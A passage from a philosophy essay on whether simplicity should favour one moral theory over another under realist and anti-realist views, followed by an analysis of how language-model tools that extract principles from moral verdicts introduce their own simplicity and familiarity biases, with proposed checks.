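Zhao accepts that such a wish protects Bennett from criticism as long as it concerns only him. But moral judgments are also about what other people should do and when we may blame them. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park and you want to see a film, it would be selfish to insist on the film. Zhao thinks it would be similarly self-assertive to condemn people for refusing to kill one to save five, if you disagreed with them only because you liked unified theories and they didn't.

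This argument could prove too much. On a non-cognitivist view, an abolitionist in a slave-owning society also has attitudes that most of his neighbours don't share, and he shouldn't give them up to be fair to his neighbours. One could reply that the abolitionist is concerned for enslaved people, while Bennett is concerned about how his own attitudes fit together. That seems a good reason to treat them differently, and it supports Zhao's conclusion about simplicity. Kagan's moral objection to unexplained distinctions would not depend on personal taste, but it seems to rest on the assumption that simplicity matters.

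As with convenience, the objection applies mainly to trading fit for unity. If M and P agree about every act, someone who likes unity can adopt M without imposing any new verdict on her neighbours.

### Consistency without simplicity

Carlsmith also finds a preference for tidy values an unconvincing reason to favor simple theories, because it seems trivial compared with suffering and death. But he distinguishes tidiness from consistency, which he doesn't regard as a matter of taste. Many people think that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. They can't follow a policy that respects all three claims, however little they care about consistency.

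Some anti-realists go further and argue that people with badly organised preferences will waste money. In an example Carlsmith uses, world A contains a few billion very happy people. In world A+, those people are even better off, and there are also a vast number of extra lives that are just worth living. World Z has as many inhabitants as A+, and their well-being is higher on average and more equal, but all of their lives are barely worth living. Many people prefer A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z. If they would pay a dollar for each switch to a world they prefer, someone could lead them from A to A+ to Z and back to A, leaving them where they started with three dollars less.

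Carlsmith likes this argument less than he used to. A person who sees the trap coming can choose one world and stick to it, and such traps seem rare in real life. To avoid them permanently, she would have to give up one of three preferences, and each may matter more to her than a few dollars.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't support simplicity. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten options from best to worst. None of these rankings contains a cycle, but very few of them follow from a short principle, so P can be just as consistent as M.

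### Seeing what one stands for

In his second essay, Carlsmith gives a different reason to look for principles. They help a person see what she is doing with her life and decide whether to carry on. In one of his examples, someone eating pork is horrified to hear of a man who keeps his dog in a tiny crate. She then remembers that farmers treat pigs in much the same way, but the thought of the pig doesn't move her. After examining her reactions to other animals, she discovers that she cares about the ones her culture treats as important.

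After this discovery, she could accept the rule and finish her dinner. Or she could think about the dog again, conclude that what she minded was its suffering, and stop eating pork even if she never feels much for pigs. Carlsmith thinks her choice partly determines what she values, so she isn't just reporting an attitude she already had.

If she gives up pork, she accepts a worse fit with her initial reactions for the sake of a principle. Simplicity doesn't decide the matter, because "help the animals that my culture values" is about as short as "help animals that suffer", and it fits her reactions better. She rejects the first principle because, once she sees it clearly, she doesn't want to live by it.

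Clear principles do make this kind of scrutiny easier. Carlsmith has some sympathy with friends who gave up utilitarianism for the view that morality is a mess, but he thinks they lost something, because a utilitarian can at least say exactly what she is trying to promote. P has the same drawback as the messy view, since its supporter may not know how much she thinks people should sacrifice for strangers until she hears about Molly. M has an explicit limit that she can accept or reject.

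However, Carlsmith warns against simplifying yourself to make yourself easier to understand. If our judge cares about keeping a promise because of the person she made it to, M misdescribes her, even if it matches all her verdicts. So M and P may not be tied for an anti-realist who wants to know what she stands for, because they attribute different concerns to her, and she can ask which of them she has or wants to have. Carlsmith also says that self-examination competes with other worthwhile activities, such as jogging, and doesn't try to say how much of it is enough.

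### Rules that everyone has to learn

We choose moral rules for a whole society partly as tools, so it matters whether people can learn them, remember them and tell when someone has broken them. For example, "give a tenth of your income to charity" is easier to teach and check than "give until giving more would hurt you more than it would help others". Zhao's objection that convenience is the wrong kind of reason therefore doesn't apply to these rules.

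With public rules, we can also weigh simplicity against a code's other benefits. Suppose a long code would do 100 units of good if nearly everyone accepted it, and a short code would do 90. If teaching uses up 30 of those units for the long code and 5 for the short one, the short code is better, by 85 to 70. If teaching the long code used up only 10, the long code would be better, by 90 to 85. A defender of M can therefore accept a simple code that conflicts with some of her considered judgments, and can explain why she doesn't simplify it further.

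But this comparison is about how much good the codes do, not how well a theory fits our judgments, and it doesn't show that the theory behind the code should be simple. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is simple so that drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. A full account of why it is wrong to drive fast past a school would mention reaction times, visibility and the number of children nearby, and it wouldn't need to be short enough for drivers to memorise.

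Rule-consequentialists separate these two levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley was arguably the first of them. He wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind but let the rules directly guide what we do. People have to learn M's code, not its principle, so the principle could be much longer than 50 words without making the code harder to teach. A supporter of P can also favour short public rules, because the duty to help others is a reason to want rules that work. She can still think that Priya's act is wrong because of the promise.

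Constructivists may see a closer connection between the rules and what makes acts wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy*, they hold that certain principles are sound because a suitable procedure would lead to them. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) bases his version on the procedure from his theory of justice, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. The principles have to be public, so they can't be too complex for citizens to understand and apply. On this view, being simple enough helps make a principle of justice correct, and isn't just evidence that it is.

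*Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* interprets Rawls as believing in moral truths that depend on the procedure, which would make him a realist in Zhao's broad sense. But his reason for wanting simple principles does not depend on whether a simple theory is more likely to match independent facts, so someone who doubts such facts exist can accept it too.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised Rawls's constructivism for making principles of justice depend on facts. If we keep rules short because people forget long ones, we must already think it important that people can follow the rules, and this more basic principle doesn't depend on how good their memories are. Gledhill's *Political Theory and Social Practices* defends constructivism against Cohen.

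Even if the defence succeeds, the requirement that rules be public only limits how complex they can be. It gives no reason to prefer the simplest rules within that limit, and P's three duties are easily simple enough to teach. The requirement also doesn't limit how complicated the procedure behind the rules can be, unless citizens have to understand that too. And Rawls designed his principles for the main institutions of a society, so they would not explain what was wrong with Priya spending her evening watching a film.

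### What each view allows

Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between realism and anti-realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* acknowledges. The case for preferring simple moral theories depends more on what purpose each view thinks a moral theory serves.

| View | Can simplicity break a tie? | Can it outweigh some loss of fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths are independent of our minds | Yes, if simple theories are more likely to be true | Yes, depending on how much more likely they are and how often our judgments are wrong |
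| Moral truths depend on a person's settled attitudes | Yes, if a simpler theory describes those attitudes better | A little, when some of her verdicts are probably slips |
| Constructivism | For public rules, yes; for the account behind them, only if the procedure requires it | The same |
| Quasi-realism | Yes, if it can make sense of conditional degrees of moral belief | Yes, on the same condition |
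| Non-cognitivism without those degrees of belief | Yes, for convenience or from personal preference | Perhaps in a person's own life, but not as a basis for condemning others |
| Error theory | No, because M and P are both untrue | No |

On the second view, what is wrong for a person depends on her settled attitudes, so there is something for her theory to get right, and a verdict she gives when tired or upset may misrepresent those attitudes. The argument from overfitting then applies, with her settled attitudes in place of the stretch of the spring. But she has no general reason to expect those attitudes to be simple. If they are complicated, a very simple theory will misdescribe them.

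An error theorist can still want a society to have moral rules, perhaps as a useful fiction, and want them to be short enough to teach. That gives her a reason to choose one code over another, but no reason to believe M or P. A realist who has no reason to think moral truth is simple is in a similar position, except that she thinks one of the two theories might be true.

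## What a language model's preference for simple principles amounts to

Until now, people have proposed moral principles themselves, but a language model, which is a program that predicts how a text will continue, can now generate them. A person gives it verdicts on cases, and it returns general principles that are supposed to account for them. We can call such a system an extractor. An extractor may have a simplicity bias, which means that it tends to return simpler principles than the verdicts require. If our judge gave an extractor her six verdicts and got back P, she would need to know how much of the result came from her and how much from the extractor before concluding that she was a pluralist.

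### From verdicts to a short list

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an extractor for choices between two texts, such as two chatbot answers to the same question. Some developers train chatbots with a written list of principles called a constitution. This extractor works in reverse, producing a list of principles from the choices. Our judge could use it by writing each case as a pair of sentences, such as "Priya acted wrongly" and "Priya did nothing wrong", and marking the one she accepts.

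The extractor has five steps:

1. A language model receives one pair at a time, with the chosen text marked, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. It does this under two sets of instructions, which makes the rules more varied.
2. A second program groups rules that have similar meanings.
3. The extractor keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records whether the rule favours the first text, favours the second or doesn't apply.
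5. The extractor drops rules that don't help to recover the choices, and rules that apply to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by their number of correct choices minus their number of incorrect ones, and keeps the best five.

To measure fit, Findeis and colleagues give a language model the five rules, ask it to choose between the texts in each pair, and count how often it matches the original choices. In one test, they made up 30 choices from three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 38 per cent of the choices without any rules and 87 per cent with the extracted rules. When they skipped steps 4 and 5 and picked rules at random, the figure fell to 52 per cent, close to chance, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from testing the rules against the choices.

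They also used real choices that people had made between chatbot answers. A stronger model, GPT-4o, matched 73 per cent of these choices without any rules and 68 per cent with five short rules. It already tended to pick the kinds of answer that most people favour, so the rules could only lower the match. When the researchers reversed every choice, the rules raised the match from 27 to 66 per cent.

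### Simplicity that the designers put in

Several of these steps would favour simple rules whichever language model someone used. The clearest is the ten-word limit. Every rule has to begin with "Select the response that", which leaves about six words for its content. P's duties fit easily, but M's principle takes about fifty words and could never appear.

The first step also favours lists like P because the model is given only one pair at a time. It can generate a rule about promises for Priya's case and a rule about harm for the stolen medicine, but it is not prompted to find what the two rules have in common. The design therefore favours short principles but does not encourage unification.

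The last step tends to remove exceptions. Suppose the judge gives 60 verdicts, and a rule about preventing disaster applies to five of them. That is about 8 per cent, so the extractor drops the rule even if it is right all five times. The ranking has a similar effect, because a rule that is right 40 times and wrong 20 times scores 20, while one that is right 15 times and never wrong scores 15.

The limit on the number of rules matters too. Findeis and colleagues varied it in the test with cats, colours and ice cream.

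| Rules allowed | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 90% |

They settled on five rules because allowing more brought little improvement. Three rules had produced all the choices, so a perfect list needed only three, but the extractor often failed to find it and did better when allowed extra rules. A longer list can therefore mean that the extractor missed a simpler one, and the judge shouldn't assume that her views have five parts just because she got back five rules.

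Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried a less restrictive design. When a rule is only moderately accurate, their extractor shows the language model some pairs that the rule gets right and some that it gets wrong, and the model rewrites the rule. The new rules are longer and often contain exceptions, such as one that favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The final list can have 30 rules.

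Across three collections of human choices and six language models, the rewritten rules raised the average match on new pairs from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Exceptions may still matter, because the language model applying the rules could supply sensible ones even when they were not written down. When Clifford and colleagues instead had each rule cast a vote and simply counted the votes, the rewritten rules raised the match from 60.7 to 64.6 per cent. So the model had been supplying some of the complexity missing from the short rules. P's defenders likewise keep their list short by leaving much of the weighing to judgment.

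How an extractor combines its rules can also make one kind of theory look simpler than another. It can rank the rules and follow the highest one that applies, or it can count votes, which is closer to weighing duties. We can write either method as a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a verdict. With 29 rules, the ranking needs 59 end points, but Clifford and colleagues prove that the vote needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384. An extractor that returns only small trees will therefore tend to describe people as ranking their duties, even if they weigh them. In English, the voting method is as short as "follow the majority", so this is another case in which simplicity depends on the language.

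### Why a familiar principle counts as short

A second source of simplicity is the language model itself. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities assigned to the words in it. If the three words of a phrase have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the phrase has probability 1/64.

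We can turn any such probability into a length. If a model gives a principle probability p, then:

description length = −log₂ p bits

A sentence with probability 1/64 has a length of 6 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. This counts as a length because two people with copies of the same model could use it to send messages in 0s and 1s. The most efficient code would give more likely sentences shorter strings, and a sentence with probability p would need about −log₂ p digits.

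Now imagine an ideal extractor that follows Bayes's rule exactly and uses the model's probabilities as its prior. In bits, multiplying the two probabilities means adding two lengths:

total length = −log₂ p(principle) − log₂ p(verdicts, given the principle)

The principle with the smallest total is the most probable. If two principles fit the verdicts equally well, the second term is the same for both, so the extractor favours the one with the more probable wording.

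A longer wording can be more probable under a language model than a shorter one. "Treat humanity always as an end, and never merely as a means" has twelve words, while "Minimise the variance of unchosen lifetime burdens" has seven. Suppose that both fit all the judge's verdicts, and that the model gives the first principle 20 bits because its training text included many discussions of Kant, and the second 35 bits because hardly anyone has written anything like it. The ideal extractor then prefers Kant's principle by 2¹⁵ to 1, or about 33,000 to 1, because it counts a principle as simple when it is close to the content of the training text.

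The same bias can outweigh some loss of fit. Suppose each verdict has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A verdict that only the unfamiliar principle matches then favours it by 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05), or about 4.2 bits.

| Verdicts that only the unfamiliar principle matches | Familiar principle's lead | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 bits | 33,000 to 1 for the familiar principle |
| 1 | 10.8 bits | 1,700 to 1 for the familiar principle |
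| 2 | 6.5 bits | 91 to 1 for the familiar principle |
| 3 | 2.3 bits | 4.8 to 1 for the familiar principle |
| 4 | −2.0 bits | 4 to 1 for the unfamiliar principle |

The 15-bit lead in this example is as large as the Akaike penalty for about ten adjustable parameters, but it is unrelated to parameters.

By this measure, P is probably simpler than M. People often write "keep your promises", "don't hurt anyone" and "help people in need", but few have written M's fifty words in a similar order. An extractor might therefore return P because its duties are familiar, even though M has fewer basic principles. Using a theory's name could reverse the result, because "Do what rule-consequentialism requires" is short and a model that has learned from enough moral philosophy might be able to expand it into something like M.

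The ideal extractor would also reject "do not harmise", because the invented word would take far more bits to encode than "harm". But a model trained on texts in the other language would have the opposite preference, so the extractor's choice gives P no more independent support than the brevity of its English wording did.

### How real models differ from the ideal

A real extractor tests only the principles its language model happens to generate, not all possible ones. In the five-step design, the model generates each principle from a single verdict, so a principle that makes sense only in light of twenty verdicts may never come up.

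The ideal extractor also compares wordings, while we usually care about ideas. Suppose one idea has a single famous wording, to which the model assigns 20 bits, and another has 1,024 possible wordings of 30 bits each. The two ideas are equally probable overall, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, but an extractor that looks for the most likely wording will always pick the famous one. Grouping similar rules, as in the second step above, doesn't solve this if the extractor then gives every group equal weight.

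The probability that a model will write a principle is not a degree of belief in it either. "An eye for an eye" is a common phrase partly because so many people quote it to reject it. The probability depends on the instructions too. A model asked to suggest rules for a children's book will favour different wordings from one asked to draft a statute. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that users like, which changes the probabilities and can bring a model's own moral leanings into its output.

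Finally, models often repeat themselves. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on problems with many correct answers. In one, a model learns which parts of a system change when someone disturbs one part, and has to suggest diagrams of what causes what. *HypoSpace* uses a complete list of the diagrams that fit the observations to count how many the model finds. It does the same with arrangements of blocks seen from above and with logical rules for inherited traits.

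The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, often gave answers that fitted. But as the number of correct answers grew, the models found a smaller share of them and gave more duplicates. Chen and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose 100 principles fit the judge's verdicts, and five of them share 98 per cent of the probability. If she runs the extractor 100 times, she should expect to see at most 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7 different principles. She could easily conclude that there were only seven. If the model gives a principle a probability of zero, she will never see it.

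### Experiments on models and simplicity

A model that returns only a few answers does not necessarily return the simplest ones. The experiments that bear on simplicity itself give mixed results, partly because they test two different abilities, predicting the next item and writing down a hypothesis.

The case for a simplicity bias begins with how developers train language models. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. Training reduces the total of −log₂ p over all the items, where p is the probability the model gave to the item that came next. This total is the number of bits needed to send the whole sequence using the model's predictions. A learner that picks up the pattern after a few items keeps the total low. Simple patterns usually take fewer examples to learn,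 so training rewards learners that find simple patterns when they fit the sequence.

To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained some small models to predict new items, as language models do, and others of the same design to reproduce items they had already seen. The tasks included fitting lines and waves to points, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The models trained to predict new items did better with few examples, but the two kinds did equally well with many. When the points came from a noisy line or a simple curve, the models trained to reproduce old items drew wiggly curves that followed the noise, like the student's cubic curve for the spring.

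*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a similar preference in models given examples consistent with both a simpler and a more complex hypothesis. In one task, the examples could have come from an equation with few terms or from one with twice as many, and the models predicted as if they had come from the shorter one. The paper explains this by likelihood, as Huemer did with lines and parabolas, without assuming that shorter equations are more probable beforehand.

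The preference should weaken as evidence accumulates. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a neural network, the kind of program on which language models are based, would start with simple shortcuts and move to more complex features only when the better predictions saved more bits than the extra complexity added. The networks in the study followed this pattern. By the same reasoning, if a complex principle takes 40 more bits to state than a simple one but saves half a bit on each verdict, it becomes the better choice after 80 verdicts. With only six verdicts, our judge should expect the simple one.

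None of this shows that a chatbot will state the simplest principle when asked for one. In Elmoznino and colleagues' work, the simple pattern was implicit in the model's predictions, and the model never had to state it. They also found that training on a huge variety of text didn't guarantee success on an unfamiliar task. GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, did worse at Mastermind than a small model trained on the game. It even did worse than a method that ignored the guesses and predicted each answer based on how often it had come up.

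Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to state their hypotheses. Each question describes a world with made-up kinds of creature, leaves out some of the facts, and lists observations that the missing facts would explain. Suppose we know that rats and squirrels are rodents, and observe that several rats and squirrels are mammals. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains all of these observations. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain them equally well, but use two hypotheses.

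Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and as strongly correct only if it also matched the simplest set of hypotheses. They also scored each answer by taking the average number of times its explanations used each hypothesis and dividing it by the same average for the simplest answer. In one example, the simplest answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. A rival answer has five hypotheses, used ten times in all, for an average of 2, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

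All seven models were right more than 80 per cent of the time, by either standard, on the easiest problems, which had only one missing fact. They did much worse when several facts were missing and the creatures' categories had more levels. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and o3 often explained nearly all the observations in the easier problems, but they found the simplest explanation less often, and this gap remained under every kind of instruction the researchers tried.

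Some models erred by ignoring a general category and giving a separate hypothesis for each of its members. Others repeated the observations as if they were hypotheses, as C does with the six verdicts. A model can therefore err towards too much complexity as well as too little. If an extractor returns P, it may have missed a principle that unifies P's duties, even if the model usually favours simple patterns when it makes predictions.

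None of these experiments tested whether models prefer simple moral principles. They used numbers, games, diagrams and invented creatures. The tests of extractors come closer, because PRISM, one of the sets of human choices they used, includes conversations about values and controversial topics. But the extracted rules were mostly about the style and content of answers, such as how detailed they were, and nobody compared simple and complex moral principles that fitted the choices equally well. The results might be different for moral principles, because a model's training text contains many familiar sayings about promises and harm but none about an invented creature.

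### What the bias is worth for different purposes

The bias is a poor guide to which moral theory is true. It would help only if true principles tend to be the ones that people have often written down. There is some reason to think they do, since many people have tried out the common principles over a long time and dropped some that led to terrible results. But a model trained on eighteenth-century books would have needed very few bits to encode "wives must obey their husbands". The bias would also count heavily against the principles people most needed, because a principle that corrected a widespread error would probably look strange at first.

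The ideal extractor could recover from this. In the example above, four verdicts were enough to overcome a disadvantage of 33,000 to 1. Real extractors can't always do so, because they can't select a principle that the model never generates, however many verdicts support it. And if the judge's verdicts come from the same culture as the training text, they may share its errors, and agreement between the two will look like independent support when it isn't.

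The bias gives even less support to a realist who hopes that morality has a single source. Her arguments are about having few basic principles, but the model's bias is towards familiar wording, which, as we saw, may favour P.

The bias is easier to defend when the aim is to predict a person's further verdicts. The target is definite, and she probably learned her morality from people who spoke and wrote much like those who produced the training text. Familiar principles may therefore describe her better than strange ones. Keeping the list short can also prevent overfitting. When Clifford and colleagues chose the original extractor's rules to give the best combined vote on the pairs they already had, the vote matched 70.5 per cent of those pairs but only 61.5 per cent of new ones. When they chose rules by their separate records, the vote matched 66.8 per cent of the old pairs and 62.7 per cent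 of the new ones. In one collection, adding more than 20 or 30 rules made predictions worse, because poor rules began to outvote good ones.

The extractor could make unusual people look ordinary, though Findeis and colleagues found some evidence that it can pick up differences. They extracted rules from two groups of people with different tastes in chatbots. The first group's rules matched 77 per cent of that group's choices but only 38 per cent of the second group's. They tested the rules on the same choices they had extracted them from, so the 77 per cent may be too high. Even if a well-known principle predicts a judge's verdicts, it may not be what she cares about.

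Simplicity is most useful when the aim is to state rules that people can follow. A ten-word limit is then reasonable, much like a round number for a speed limit, and familiar words save people from learning new ones. But a short rule is only useful if people understand it the same way. Clifford and colleagues gave different language models the same rules and pairs of texts. Even when two models treated a rule as relevant, their answers about which text it favoured differed in about 28 per cent of cases. A single model's answer changed on a second attempt in about 20 per cent, so most of the disagreement may have been inconsistency, but some came from different interpretations of the rule. The longer rules with exceptions brought hardly any improvement. People might agree more than models do, and someone should check this before a school or hospital adopts such a list.

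Conflicts between rules are another problem. With the original extractor's rules, a language model's verdicts matched those from a simple count of votes only 73 per cent of the time. A list that includes "keep promises" and "help others" doesn't settle whether Malory should go shopping with Chris or help Sam with the burst pipes. Anyone who publishes such a list as a set of usable rules has to add weights or a ranking, or say who will decide when the rules conflict.

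### Checking how much the extractor contributed

The easiest check is to change the limits. Our judge could run the extractor with rules of up to 10, 25 and 60 words, and in one run ask it for a single principle behind all her verdicts. If the longer rules only add detail to the short ones, the short rules are just summaries of her views. But if she gets P with a limit of 10 words and something like M with a limit of 60, the limit determined which principle she got.

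She can also reword the principles. "Help people in need" and "reduce unmet need among others" mean nearly the same thing, so if the extractor ranks them very differently, it is responding to the wording. For a principle she takes seriously, she could collect a dozen paraphrases and check whether most of them still rank high. Replacing a famous sentence with a plain one is especially useful because it removes the advantage that Kant's principle had in the example.

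Fit needs its own check, since a language model may reproduce the judge's verdicts without using the principles. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines a related method, in which a language model uses an explanation to predict another program's answers. The model often predicted them well without an explanation, apparently because it could solve the original problem itself. On easy problems, adding an explanation changed its predictions very little. Almost anyone can guess that Priya acted wrongly, so a high score on her case is no evidence for a principle about promises.

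The judge should therefore compare the score with the model's scores when it has no principles and when it has somebody else's. Reversing all the verdicts, as Findeis and colleagues did with the choices between chatbot answers, is a harder test because the principles then contradict the model's own opinions. But the researchers suspect that a few contrary rules can make a model contrary in general, so that it answers correctly even on pairs that none of the rules covers.

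An extractor could report how well it does at each level of complexity, both on verdicts it has used and on verdicts it hasn't, instead of giving one list with one score. The figures below are invented.

| Rules allowed | Fit with the verdicts used | Fit with new verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 81% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 79% |
| 10 | 92% | 78% |
| 30 | 98% | 71% |

The list of five is the best choice for prediction, though someone who wants rules to teach might prefer the list of three and accept a loss of two percentage points. The list of 30 fits the old verdicts best but is clearly overfitted. If the extractor had used a single score, its designer would have chosen between the lists for everyone.

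A table like this can't separate lists that fit equally well, and there may be many of them. When Clifford and colleagues ran the original extractor on the PRISM choices with two different language models, the resulting lists matched 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of new choices. But one list was about things like showing understanding of the user's concerns, and the other was about inviting further discussion and giving practical advice. The judge should run several models and compare all the lists that tie. If those lists differ on what matters, her verdicts haven't settled the question.

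Researchers could measure the bias directly by testing the extractor on principles they already know. They could write a version of P with definite weights and three exceptions, work out its verdicts on 200 cases, and see whether the extractor recovers the weights and exceptions or returns a simpler list. They could then do the same with a theory that is simple. The test with cats, colours and ice cream also used known rules, but all three were short and had no exceptions, so it couldn't show whether the extractor would have simplified more complicated ones.
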